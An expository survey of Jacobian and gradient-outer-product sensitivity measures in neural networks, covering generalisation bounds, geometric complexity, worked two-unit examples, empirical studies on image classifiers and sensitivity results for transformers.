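# Jacobian and gradient-outer-product measures of neural network complexity, and what they say about generalisation

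## Background: the generalisation gap, Jacobians and gradient outer products

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets so that the function fits a collection of examples. Jacobian and gradient-outer-product measures describe how sensitive the trained function is, meaning how far its output moves when an input or a weight changes slightly. Learning theorists study them because a function that changes gently seems simpler than one that changes sharply, and simpler functions might do better on new data. It is not obvious how far this holds for large networks, or how much of it anyone can prove.

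### The generalisation gap

The loss measures how wrong the network is on an example. Training lowers the average loss over the n training examples, but in use the average loss on new examples from the same source matters. The generalisation gap is the average loss on new examples minus the average loss on the training examples. For a classifier, the average loss is often the error rate. Standard theory assumes that training examples and new examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Because that distribution is unknown, experimenters estimate the loss on new data from a test set kept out of training.

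A classifier that labels every picture "cat" has almost no generalisation gap but is useless, so a small gap alone does not make a network good. Telgarsky (2021), in *Deep learning theory lecture notes*, therefore splits the error on new data into three parts: approximation (whether the chosen family of networks contains a good function), optimisation (whether training finds one that fits the training data), and generalisation (the gap). Sensitivity measures are candidates for explaining the gap.

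Classical theory explains the generalisation gap by capacity, the richness of the class of functions that an architecture can express. The best-known measure of capacity is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that functions in the class can label in every possible way. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2017) reports that the VC dimension of standard networks grows as the number of weights times the depth, up to logarithmic factors. This leads to bounds on the gap. For convolutional networks, *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (2025) quotes a bound that grows as √(PL/n), where P is the number of parameters, L the number of layers and n the number of training examples.

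That formula gives no useful limit for large networks. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained a small version of the Inception image classifier, with 1,649,402 parameters, on the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes. Even with L set to 1 and all constants ignored, √(PL/n) is about 5.7, while the difference in error rates it is supposed to limit cannot exceed 1. Without explicit regularisation, the network correctly classified 100% of the training pictures and 85.75% of the test pictures, a gap of about 14 percentage points.

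They then replaced every training label with a random class and trained the same network again. It still reached 100% accuracy on the training set, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, which is chance level. On ImageNet, a larger collection with 1,000 classes, a bigger Inception network fitted 95.20% of about a million random labels. On CIFAR-10, the architecture, parameter count and optimiser were the same for true and random labels, but the generalisation gap grew from 14 points to 90, so no quantity that depends on the architecture alone can account for both results.

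*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains why the random-label experiment rules out the reply that training reaches only a small, simple part of the class. If the reachable functions formed a simple class, they could not have fitted random labels and training error would have been high, but the trained networks did fit them.

Parameter count is also a poor measure of capacity. Neyshabur and colleagues note that adding hidden units can reduce the error on new data even when the training error cannot fall any further. Nor does a small count guarantee low capacity. The family of sine curves sin(αx), which Sterkenburg and colleagues cite, has one parameter but an infinite VC dimension.

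### Capacity of a class and complexity of one function

The same class contains both the network that generalises and the network that memorised noise, so explaining generalisation requires examining the particular function that training returned. Complexity, unlike capacity, is a property of that one function and may be measured on particular data.

A theorem about the generalisation gap still needs a class of functions, and Neyshabur and colleagues describe how to define one from a measure of individual functions. Given any rule M that assigns each function a non-negative number, the class contains all functions for which M is at most some level α. If this class has low capacity, then all its members have a small gap, including the trained network. Because the level depends on the trained network, a proof must cover a range of levels in advance, which makes the bound slightly looser at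 each level.

Sterkenburg and colleagues object that many accounts of deep learning call a property simplicity and treat that label as a reason to expect good generalisation, without showing why the property would lead to it. These accounts start from the finding that training tends to find functions with the property, which might be a small norm. But a class made up entirely of complicated functions can have very low capacity, and the classical guarantees still apply to it. The objection is fair when a measure merely correlates with good test results. It has less force when someone has bounded the capacity of the restricted class, where the problem is more often that the bound is true but far too large.

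A useful measure should also track generalisation in experiments. Neyshabur and colleagues say it should be lower for networks trained on true labels than for those trained on random labels, fall as added hidden units improve generalisation, and distinguish networks that generalise well from those that generalise poorly, even when all of them fit their training data perfectly.

### Layers and the two Jacobians

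A feedforward network computes its output in layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a weight matrix, and every layer except the last then applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. In a classifier, the last layer's outputs are the logits, one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

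For a given input x, each ReLU either passes its number on or blocks it. A diagonal matrix D with a 1 for every open unit and a 0 for every closed one has the same effect, so a network with three weight matrices (leaving out additive constants) is

f(x) = W₃ D₂ W₂ D₁ W₁ x.

The matrices D₁ and D₂ depend on x, but they stay constant under small enough changes to x, unless x lies exactly where some unit switches. Near x the network is therefore a linear map, and its matrix W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁ is the input Jacobian. The Jacobian has one row per output and one column per input coordinate, and each entry is the rate at which that output changes with that coordinate.

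The weight Jacobian holds the derivatives of the same outputs, at the same data point, with respect to the weights. It has one column per weight, so for a classifier with ten logits and a million weights it has ten rows and a million columns. When the network has a single output, each Jacobian has one row, and its transpose is the gradient.

Both definitions differentiate the network's output, but many papers differentiate the loss instead. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is the gradient of the output multiplied by the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. For squared loss, that derivative is zero wherever the output equals its target, so the loss gradient is also zero there, however steep the network's function is.

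### The outer product and its trace

Let g be the gradient of a single output, a column of d numbers. The outer product ggᵀ is the d-by-d matrix whose entry in row i and column j is gᵢgⱼ. Its average over the data distribution is the expected gradient outer product, and its average over a finite sample is the average gradient outer product, or AGOP. *Feature learning as alignment* (Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala, 2024) uses the expected version for the unknown target function behind the labels and the AGOP for the trained network, but both apply to any differentiable function. For a network with several outputs and Jacobian J, the matrix to average is JᵀJ.

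The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries. The diagonal entries of ggᵀ are the squares gᵢ², so

tr(ggᵀ) = g₁² + … + g_d² = ‖g‖².

The trace is a sum, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Hence

tr E[ggᵀ] = E‖g‖², and for several outputs tr E[JᵀJ] = E‖J‖²,

where E stands for the average over data and ‖J‖² is the sum of all squared entries of J. With derivatives over inputs this number is the input trace; with derivatives over weights it is the weight trace. The input trace of the logits, averaged over the training set, also goes by the name of geometric complexity, and the weight trace is a close relative of the Fisher information of statistics.

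This identity lets us compute the trace from the length of each gradient, without forming the outer product, which has a trillion entries for a million weights. The trace also measures how sensitive the output is to random noise. If we add independent noise of variance σ² to every coordinate of the input, the output changes, to first order, by the inner product of g with the noise. The mean square of this change is σ²‖g‖², which averages over the data to σ² times the input trace. The same holds for noise in the weights and the weight trace.

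### A network with two hidden units

A network small enough for pencil and paper shows all of this. Take f(x) = v·relu(Wx), with

W = [[2, 0], [0, 1]] and v = (1, 1),

and let the data consist of two inputs, (1, 1) and (1, −1). The first makes Wx equal to (2, 1), so both hidden units are open and the output is 3. The second makes it (2, −1), so the lower unit closes and the output is 2.

When both units are open, the function is 2x₁ + x₂ and its input gradient is (2, 1). When only the upper unit is open, the function is 2x₁ and its gradient is (2, 0).

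The weight gradient includes the derivatives with respect to all four entries of W, even those that are zero, and the two entries of v. The derivative with respect to an entry of v is the value of the corresponding hidden unit. The derivatives with respect to a row of W are the input multiplied by the corresponding unit's entry of v if that unit is open, and zeros if it is closed. At (1, 1), the entries of v contribute 2² + 1² = 5 to the gradient's squared length and the entries of W contribute 4, for a total of 9. At (1, −1), the entries of v contribute 4 and the upper row of W contributes 1² + (−1)² = 2, for a total of 6.

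| Input | Output | Input gradient | Squared input gradient | Squared weight gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3 | (2, 1) | 5 | 9 |
| (1, −1) | 2 | (2, 0) | 4 | 6 |
| Average | | | 4.5 | 7.5 |

So the input trace is 4.5 and the weight trace is 7.5. The matrix route gives the same input trace. The two outer products are [[4, 2], [2, 1]] and [[4, 0], [0, 0]], and their average is

[[4, 1], [1, 0.5]],

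with diagonal sum 4 + 0.5 = 4.5. The matrix holds more than its trace does: the entry 4 against the entry 0.5 shows that the function depends far more on the first coordinate than on the second.

### Norms, Lipschitz constants and margins

Two norms measure the size of a matrix. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so the trace identity gives a mean squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector, and it never exceeds the Frobenius norm. For the matrix W above, the Frobenius norm is √5 (about 2.24) and the spectral norm is 2.

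The Lipschitz constant of a function over a region is the largest ratio of output change to input change between any two points there. For the two-unit network it is √5 (about 2.24) over the whole plane, because the steepest gradient at any input is (2, 1). The square root of the input trace, about 2.12, is the corresponding average over the two data points. The two numbers are close here, but a network with many units may be very steep where there are no data, and its Lipschitz constant is then a poor guide to its typical behaviour. Telgarsky says that one bound for deep networks would ideally use an "average Lipschitz" quantity instead of the worst case, but judged in 2021 that the field was still far from achieving this. The input trace is an obvious candidate for such an average.

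Sensitivity means little, though, without the scale of the outputs. Doubling v in the example doubles every output and raises the input trace from 4.5 to 18, but doubling all of a classifier's logits changes none of its predictions. The margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, doubles along with the outputs, so it can serve as the scale. Neyshabur and colleagues point out that the usual cross-entropy loss keeps pushing the outputs up after the training error has reached zero, so the raw size of the weights mostly depends on when training stopped. They divide by the margin before comparing networks, and they use the margin at the fifth percentile of the training points because the smallest margin depends too much on a few odd examples.

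### Vacuous and tight bounds

A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits the error on new data to something computable from the training data plus a complexity term, with high probability over the draw of the training set. Margins enter the bound through a modified loss called the ramp loss. *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (Nong and Ledent, 2026) gives the usual definition, in which the loss is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer with margin at least γ, and falls in a straight line in between. The ramp loss is never smaller than the error, so the error on new data is at most the average ramp loss on the training data plus the gap between the expected ramp loss on new data and that average. The line has a steepness of 1/γ, so a wider margin makes the loss less sensitive to the outputs and the bound smaller, provided that most training points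 reach the margin.

A bound is vacuous when it is at or above the trivial value, which is 100% for an error rate, because it then guarantees nothing. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, note that on MNIST, a set of small pictures of handwritten digits, bounds from the VC dimension are already vacuous for a first layer of 72 hidden units, which has about as many weights as MNIST has training pictures. For language models, the trivial value is the loss of a random guess over the vocabulary. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) gives this value as 15.6 bits for the small version of GPT-2. Its bound, which is based on the dimension of the model's feature space, is 14.8 bits with a calibration sample of 200,000, but with a sample of 32,000 it is 20.1 bits and therefore vacuous.

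A bound is tight when it is close to the test error, which is a much stronger property than being non-vacuous. *Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound of 12.4% on the error of a CIFAR-10 network whose test error is 4.3%. The method evaluates the network's internal representation on held-out parts of the data and doesn't use weight norms or parameter counts.

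Label noise limits how small any bound on the gap can be. If even the best possible classifier errs at rate q, a network that fits every training label has a gap of at least q, however much data there is. Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that such bounds are vacuous. That seems too strong when q is small, since a bound slightly above q would still guarantee low test error for such a network.

**Rademacher complexity** measures the capacity of a class of functions on a given sample. Give each of the n training points a random sign, +1 or −1, find the function in the class whose outputs agree best with the signs, and average that best agreement over many draws of the signs. A class with a single function scores 0, because the function cannot adapt to the signs, and a class that can produce every pattern of signs scores 1. Telgarsky's version of the main theorem applies this measure to the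 losses of the functions. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class has a gap of at most twice this complexity plus 3√(ln(2/δ)/2n). The last term is only about 0.02 for 50,000 examples and δ = 0.01, but the complexity term can be large. Zhang and colleagues observe that their random-label experiment is nearly a direct measurement of Rademacher complexity, and that it puts the value for an unrestricted network close to 1, which is too large for the theorem to guarantee anything. Restricting the class can lower the complexity. For linear functions with weight vectors of length at most B, on inputs of length at most 1, it is at most B/√n, whatever the number of weights. Norm-product bounds, which multiply the norms of all the layers, are attempts to extend this result to deep networks.

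**PAC-Bayes bounds** start from a different place (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, begins with a choice among M functions fixed in advance. For losses between 0 and 1, the gap is then at most √(ln(M/δ)/2n) for all of them at once, with probability at least 1 − δ, and ln M is the price of choosing. A network has infinitely many possible weight settings, so this price would be infinite. PAC-Bayes theory replaces the single chosen function with a probability distribution Q over weights, and replaces ln M with the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), a measure of how far Q lies from a distribution P fixed before anyone saw the data. In a simplified form, the average error of a network drawn from Q exceeds its average training error by at most

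√((KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / (2(n − 1))).

Dziugaite and Roy centred Q near a trained network and adjusted its centre and width numerically to make the bound small. On a two-class version of MNIST, they obtained bounds of 16% to 22% for networks with far more weights than examples, while the error on held-out data was about 3%. The guarantee covers the network with random noise in its weights, which differs slightly from the trained network. Widening Q reduces its divergence from P as long as Q stays narrower than P, but the added noise must not spoil the fit to the training data. The gradients with respect to the weights determine, to first order, how much this noise changes the output. In the two-unit example, noise of variance σ² in each of the six weights changes the output by 7.5σ² in mean square, so a smaller weight trace allows a wider Q.

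## The trace over inputs: how sensitive the trained function is around the data

The input trace measures the average response to small input noise, and the calculation for a single output extends to several. Take a trained network f with d input coordinates and k outputs, and let J be its input Jacobian at a data point x. Add to x a random vector ξ whose coordinates are independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and a small variance σ². To first order the output changes by Jξ, whose i-th entry is the sum of Jᵢⱼξⱼ over all j. Squaring that entry produces products ξⱼξₘ, which average to zero when j and m differ and to σ² when they are equal. Only the squared entries of J remain:

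E‖f(x + ξ) − f(x)‖² ≈ σ² Σᵢⱼ Jᵢⱼ² = σ²‖J‖².

Averaging over the data gives σ² times the input trace. In the two-unit network of the previous section, the gradient at (1, 1) is (2, 1), so noise with σ = 0.1 changes the output by 2ξ₁ + ξ₂, which has a mean square of 0.05. For a ReLU network the formula is exact as long as the noise doesn't switch any unit on or off.

Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, use this derivation to interpret the Jacobian norm as average-case sensitivity. Worst-case sensitivity can be much higher. Suppose the Jacobian for a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 input numbers, responds to only one direction, with stretching factor s. An adversary who moves the picture a distance r in that direction changes the output by rs. Random noise of the same typical length spreads over all 3,072 directions and changes the output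 by only about rs/55.

### Geometric complexity

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022), in *Why neural networks find simple solutions*, gave the name geometric complexity to the input trace of the logits, averaged over a dataset D:

GC(f, D) = (1/|D|) Σ ‖J(x)‖², summed over the points x in D.

For a linear map f(x) = Ax + b the Jacobian is A everywhere, so the geometric complexity is ‖A‖², the sum of the squared weights, whatever the data. A constant function scores zero. A ReLU network is linear on each of many pieces of the input space, with a matrix Aᵢ on piece i. If nᵢ data points fall in that piece, then

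GC(f, D) = Σᵢ (nᵢ/|D|) ‖Aᵢ‖².

The two-unit network has one data point in a piece with squared norm 5 and one in a piece with squared norm 4, so the average is 4.5. If three of four points were in the steeper piece and the fourth in the other, the average for the same function would be 4.75. Pieces that contain no data don't affect the average, however steep they are.

The formula resembles the classical Dirichlet energy, which is half the integral of ‖∇f‖² over a region. In one dimension, the length of the function's graph is the integral of √(1 + f′²). For small slopes this integrand is about 1 + f′²/2, so a curve with little Dirichlet energy is also short. At a slope of 3 the approximation gives 5.5, while the true value is 3.16, so steep stretches add far more to the energy than to the length. Dherin and colleagues fitted a large ReLU network to ten points on a parabola and found that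 throughout training the curve stayed about as short as possible for its current training error.

*Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026) makes the same argument in higher dimensions, using the graph's volume instead of its length. It notes that nobody can compute the exact integral over the whole input space of a deep network, so people average over training points instead. Geometric complexity therefore gives more weight to the energy in regions with more data.

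The Lipschitz constant L bounds geometric complexity from above. At each point the squared Frobenius norm is at most min(k, d) times the squared spectral norm, and the spectral norm is at most L, so

GC(f, D) ≤ min(k, d) · L².

For a classifier with ten classes, the factor is 10. No inequality holds in the other direction, because steep pieces of the function that contain no data raise L but not the geometric complexity. Dherin and colleagues also point out that one can compute the geometric complexity of a large network exactly, whereas only loose upper bounds are available for its Lipschitz constant.

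Adding layers can reduce geometric complexity. In a residual network, each block adds a correction to a running vector. *On residual network depth* (2025) multiplies the corrections by a small number λ and expands in λ. If A is the Jacobian without the blocks and λB is what they add to first order, then the squared norm of the full Jacobian is ‖A‖² + 2λ⟨A, B⟩ plus terms of order λ², where ⟨A, B⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. That sum can be negative, and the blocks then make the function less sensitive.

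### Estimating the trace with random projections

Computing the whole Jacobian usually takes one backward pass through the network for each output. That means ten passes for CIFAR-10 and a thousand for ImageNet. A random projection needs one. Draw a vector v of k random signs, and compute the gradient of the single number v·f(x) with respect to x. This gradient is Jᵀv, and by the same cancellation as in the noise calculation

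E‖Jᵀv‖² = ‖J‖².

The matrix J = [[1, 0], [1, 1]] has squared norm 3. The signs v = (1, 1) give Jᵀv = (2, 1), with squared length 5, and the signs v = (1, −1) give (0, −1), with squared length 1. The two squared lengths average to 3, the squared norm of J. A single draw can be far off, but its standard deviation is at most √2 times the true value, and the errors average out over examples. With one draw for each of 1,000 examples of similar Jacobian norm, the trace estimate has a relative standard error of at most about 4.5%.

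One can also project on the input side, by adding noise to the input and measuring how far the output moves, which requires no backward passes. *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity* (Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran, 2020) did this for image classifiers in 0.085 seconds per measurement, compared with 1.165 seconds for the Jacobian. Its statistic is the variance of the change in the average logit, which is related to the trace but not equal to it.

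Cruder sampling also seems to work. Munn, Dherin and Gonzalvo (2024), in *The Impact of Geometric Complexity on Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, used random subsets of the examples, the Jacobian's entries or the outputs to estimate the geometric complexity of a ResNet-18 (an 18-layer convolutional residual network) trained on CIFAR-100. Over 20 trials, the estimates stayed close to the value computed without sampling.

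### Choices that change the number

Papers that use the term "Jacobian norm" often measure different quantities. They can differentiate a classifier's logits or its softmax probabilities, which are the exponentiated logits divided by their sum. They can also average over training or test points, and average either the norm or its square.

| Work | Output | Data points | Quantity averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
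| Novak and colleagues | softmax probabilities | test | norm |
| Dherin and colleagues | logits | training | squared norm |
| Forouzesh and colleagues | logits | test | squared response to noise |
| Munn and colleagues | last layer before the logits | training | squared norm |

Squaring the Jacobian norm before averaging gives outliers much more weight. If the norm is 1 at 99 points and 100 at one point, the average norm is 1.99, but the root-mean-square norm is about 10.

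The choice between training and test points may matter less. Forouzesh and colleagues compared the two for a few architectures and got practically the same values, but they measured logits. The choice could matter more for softmax probabilities, which are nearly constant around the training points when a network fits them with great confidence.

The evidence conflicts on whether the Jacobian of the logits or of the softmax probabilities better predicts test performance. Novak and colleagues mention in a footnote that the logit Jacobian predicted it less well. Forouzesh and colleagues found the opposite on four convolutional architectures trained on CIFAR-10, where the correlation with test loss was 0.414 for the logit Jacobian and 0.116 for the softmax Jacobian. Their own noise measure, computed before the softmax, had a correlation of 0.648.

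Part of the disagreement may arise because Novak and colleagues predicted the gap in accuracy, while Forouzesh and colleagues predicted the cross-entropy loss on test data. Multiplying all logits by ten leaves accuracy unchanged, but the loss on wrongly classified points rises roughly tenfold and the squared logit Jacobian rises a hundredfold. A measure that grows with the scale of the logits therefore has an advantage when predicting the loss but not when predicting accuracy.

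The trace also depends on the scale of the inputs. Storing pixel values between 0 and 1 instead of between 0 and 255 multiplies the trace of an equivalent network by 65,025, so traces are only comparable between networks that receive the same data in the same units.

### Thousands of fully connected networks

Novak and colleagues ran the largest early test of the idea. They drew settings at random for 335,671 fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with widths from 1 to 65,536, depths from 2 to 65, five activation functions and five optimisers. Their main CIFAR-10 comparison covers the 2,160 networks that classified every training image correctly, so differences in test accuracy between them are differences in the generalisation gap.

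Networks with a larger Jacobian norm had a larger generalisation gap. The pattern also appeared on CIFAR-100, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). Parameter count did not explain it, because the network that generalised best had about 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest one that could fit the data. Training loss did not explain it either, because the best network's loss was many orders of magnitude higher than that of some networks that generalised much worse.

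Novak and colleagues also tested a less successful measure, the number of times units switch as a picture slides sideways, which indicates how many linear pieces the function has near the data. Across networks of different sizes, this count did not generally track the generalisation gap, because larger networks have more units that can switch.

Many settings vary at once in a large survey, so the study also compared pairs of networks that differed in only one setting. Four changes reduced both the generalisation gap and the Jacobian norm: training on true instead of random labels, adding shifted and flipped copies of the pictures, using ReLUs instead of HardSigmoid units (which level off for large inputs), and training on small batches instead of the full dataset. The batch-size comparison is less clean because full-batch training in the study always used a different kind of optimiser, L-BFGS.

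They then measured the sensitivity of a 20-layer network trained on MNIST along an ellipse through three training digits, averaging over 128 training runs. The Jacobian norm dropped sharply near each digit, and it was lower between digits of the same class than between digits of different classes. Along random ellipses, far from any real digit, it stayed uniform. The softmax could produce these dips by itself, because its probabilities level off at confidently classified points, but the density of unit switches, which does not involve the softmax, showed the same pattern. This is good evidence that average sensitivity over the data measures something that worst-case sensitivity over the whole input space does not.

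This result is only a correlation, found in fully connected networks on small images. Forouzesh and colleagues extended it to convolutional networks and to a regression task, predicting Boston house prices. To explain it, they split the expected squared error into bias (how far the average prediction over many training runs is from the truth) and variance (how much predictions differ between runs). Under strong assumptions about random weights and inputs, the variance is proportional to the sensitivity. When training error is near zero and data are plentiful, bias is small, so sensitivity should track the test loss. The argument does not apply when bias is large, and the match was indeed poorer for networks trained on few examples.

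### Single test points and softmax saturation

Can the Jacobian norm also show which individual predictions are wrong? Consider two classes, where p is the probability of the correct one and z is the difference between the two logits. Then

∇p = p(1 − p)∇z.

The factor p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.25, and falls to about 0.001 at both p = 0.999 and p = 0.001. A confidently wrong network therefore has as small a Jacobian as a confidently right one if their logits are equally steep.

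For many classes, Novak and colleagues derived an approximate version in terms of the cross-entropy loss l = −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct class. The length of the gradient of p is proportional to e⁻ˡ(1 − e⁻ˡ), up to a factor that stays between fixed limits. The derivation assumes that the logits' gradients have similar lengths everywhere and leaves out the inner products between them. Measurements on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images nevertheless followed the curve closely.

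As the formula predicts, some misclassified images had Jacobian norms many orders of magnitude smaller than correctly classified ones. The images with the highest norms were mostly misclassified. A large softmax Jacobian norm therefore suggests that a prediction may be wrong, but a small one is little help in judging whether it is right.

In the two-class case, the gradient of the log-probability is (1 − p)∇z, which still vanishes for confident correct answers but not for confident wrong ones. *RobustVLA* (2025), which trains models that control robots from camera images and instructions, penalises the squared gradient of the log-probability of an action with respect to the observation. The stated reason is that this gradient is never shorter than the gradient of the probability itself, so limiting it limits both. The paper also caps the penalty so that single observations don't dominate.

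### Double descent and the effect of penalties

As a network gets wider, its test loss often falls, rises around the width at which it can only just fit the training data, and then falls again. This pattern, called double descent, is hard to explain with any theory that equates complexity with the number of parameters. Dherin and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at widths from 1 to 128, where 64 is standard, with three random seeds for each width. Geometric complexity also followed a double-descent curve as width increased. The test loss formed a single U when plotted against geometric complexity instead of width, which is the shape classical theory predicts for a complexity measure.

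The result is striking, but it comes from one architecture on one dataset. The points are noisy, and the fitted curve is a degree-six polynomial, which can take many shapes. The result is stronger evidence that width is a poor proxy for complexity than that geometric complexity is the right one.

The same paper tests whether common ways of improving generalisation also lower geometric complexity. Weight decay adds the sum of squared weights to the training loss. For a linear map, this is exactly a penalty on geometric complexity. For a ReLU network, shrinking the weight matrices tends to shrink their product in the Jacobian. A spectral penalty adds the squared spectral norm of each layer, which limits the Lipschitz constant and therefore the geometric complexity. In ResNet-18 experiments on CIFAR-10, stronger penalties of either kind gave lower geometric complexity at the point of best test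 accuracy. Higher learning rates and smaller batches also lowered it.

Part of this decrease may occur because weight decay shrinks the logits, which by itself lowers geometric complexity. Dherin and colleagues did not divide by the margin, so their measurements can't separate a smoother decision rule from the same rule with smaller outputs.

Penalising the Jacobian itself is a more direct test. *DREG* (2026) proposes a layer-by-layer variant and traces the idea to two earlier methods. Contractive autoencoders penalise the Jacobian of a learned encoding, and double backpropagation applied a similar penalty to a whole network, which took considerable computation. Dherin and colleagues added geometric complexity to the training loss and saw test accuracy rise as the penalty grew. They repeated this with five seeds on MNIST. Their CIFAR-10 result is weak evidence, because they had one seed and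 stopped before accuracy had peaked, as the penalty made training so slow.

The measured effect of label noise on sensitivity depends heavily on when the network is measured. In Dherin and colleagues' experiments, geometric complexity fell as the proportion of wrong training labels rose from 0 to 25%, whereas Novak and colleagues found that random labels made networks more sensitive. Dherin and colleagues measured at peak test accuracy, probably before the network had memorised most of the wrong labels. Noisy labels also discourage confident predictions, which keeps the logits small. Novak and colleagues measured networks after they had perfectly fitted entirely random labels, which requires a function that changes steeply between neighbouring pictures with unrelated labels.

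### Embeddings and transfer learning

Transfer learning trains a network on a large source task and reuses most of it for a target task with few examples. The reused part maps an input to an embedding, the vector that enters the final layer. Munn and colleagues related the geometric complexity of the embedding to neural collapse, the tendency of a trained classifier to gather the embeddings of each class tightly around the class average.

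The connection rests on the Poincaré inequality, which holds for many data distributions and bounds the variance of a function by a constant c times its mean squared gradient. If an embedding changes gently with the input, then the embeddings of one class cannot spread far. Let NC be the average spread within two classes divided by the squared distance between their means, so that a smaller NC means more collapse. For k balanced classes whose means lie at distances dᵢⱼ from one another, Munn and colleagues prove

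NC ≤ (c · GC/(k − 1)) Σ 1/dᵢⱼ², summed over pairs of different classes.

The distances also make the right-hand side independent of the embedding's scale, since halving the embedding divides both GC and every dᵢⱼ² by four. Geometric complexity therefore matters only relative to the distances between classes, much as the margin sets the scale for logits.

Munn and colleagues pre-trained a ResNet-18 on the source classes of CIFAR-FS, a version of CIFAR-100 for learning from few examples, and varied the learning rate, batch size and weight decay. Networks with lower geometric complexity on the source classes showed more collapse on classes left out of pre-training, and classified them more accurately when given five examples of each. A VGG-16, another convolutional network, behaved the same way on mini-ImageNet.

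The theory requires the target classes to be combinations of source classes, as "dog" combines breeds. Munn and colleagues concede that this is hard to check in practice. Their experiments changed geometric complexity through learning rate, batch size and weight decay, which also affect much else, so the results do not show that lowering geometric complexity by other means would help.

### Stable regions around training points

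The trace adds up sensitivity over all input directions, while *Neural Expansion* (2026) examines directions one at a time. Its main measure is the generalisation interval, the distance one can move from a training point in a given direction before the predicted class changes. The directions come from the singular value decomposition of the Jacobian of the last layer before the logits. This decomposition gives perpendicular input directions and the factor by which the network stretches each one. The squares of these factors add up to the Jacobian's squared Frobenius norm.

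In a CIFAR-10 network with 3,072 inputs, only 10 to 15 of these factors were clearly above zero, so a few directions account for almost all of the trace. A Jacobian for the ten logits can have at most ten non-zero factors because it has ten rows, but the layer before the logits usually has many more units, which makes the limit there much higher.

The paper proves that the interval in direction i is at least

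(g − δ)/(√c · ‖W‖ · sᵢ),

where g is the margin, c the number of classes, W the last weight matrix with its spectral norm, sᵢ the stretching factor and δ a limit on the error of the linear approximation. A small sᵢ gives a long guaranteed interval, provided that the approximation holds over the whole distance. In an MNIST network the average interval grew from about 7 after one epoch (one pass through the training data) to 11.5 after fifty, in the paper's units. It grew in the insensitive directions and shrank in the sensitive ones.

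*Neural Expansion* also manipulated the intervals by changing the training. One version rewarded correct answers on perturbed training inputs, and another rewarded confident wrong answers on them.

| Model | Ordinary training | Longer intervals | Shorter intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 87.4% | 89.0% | 75.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 85.3% | 86.4% | 77.9% |

These are test accuracies over three seeds. The paper takes them as evidence that the intervals play a causal role, but the gains of 1.1 to 1.7 points, though real, do not single out the intervals as the cause. Teaching a network wrong answers close to its training data would harm it under almost any theory, and rewarding right answers there is ordinary data augmentation. Misclassified test pictures also tended to lie within the stable regions of training examples from the wrong class, so the regions help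 explain how a network reaches its answer but do not show whether the answer is right.

### Language models

The definition is harder to apply to text because a word cannot change by a small amount. One option is to differentiate with respect to the embedding vectors that represent the words inside the model. Another is to count the discrete input changes that alter the output. For a function that maps a string of bits to 0 or 1, the sensitivity at a string is the number of positions where flipping one bit changes the output. This equals the sum of the squared output changes over all single flips, so its average over strings is a discrete counterpart of the input trace.

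Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, tend towards low sensitivity by this count. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) trained transformers and LSTMs, an older type of sequence model, on bit strings with random labels. Sensitivity rose during training for both, but transformers that fitted the data perfectly ended up much less sensitive than the LSTMs. Sensitivity also rose during training on two collections of film reviews.

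*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024), by Hahn and Rofin, proves that for long inputs a transformer can fit a sensitive function only at a sharp minimum, where small changes to the weights raise the loss steeply. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that, for sufficiently long inputs, a randomly initialised transformer always has some input string where flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged. The theory predicts that even a function as simple as copying the first bit should be effectively unlearnable, but trained transformers did learn it at practical lengths, so the theorems describe a tendency on very long inputs more than a limit that users would meet.

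Penalties on sensitivity have had mixed effects. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) rewarded transformers for keeping their outputs steady under random input noise. This cut the training time needed by about 35% on synthetic problems and 75% on next-token prediction, in tasks that show grokking, where a model performs well on new data only long after it has fitted the training data. *The Geometric Alignment Tax* (2026) penalised the Jacobian of the hidden states with respect to the input embeddings in small sequence models. Raising the penalty a thousandfold lifted one model's stability score only from 0.467 to 0.491, and prediction got worse because the hidden states lost fine distinctions between tokens.

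Saturation returns at the output of a language model. If h is the final hidden state, wᵢ the weight vector of token i and oᵢ its probability, then the squared Jacobian norm of the probabilities with respect to h is

Σᵢ oᵢ² ‖wᵢ − w̄‖², where w̄ = Σⱼ oⱼwⱼ.

*Beyond Confidence* (2026) derives this norm exactly, without statistical assumptions about the weights. When one token has nearly all the probability, w̄ is nearly that token's weight vector and every other oᵢ is close to zero, so the sum is also close to zero whether or not the token is correct. The formula also covers only the final layer, so it leaves out how h depends on the text.

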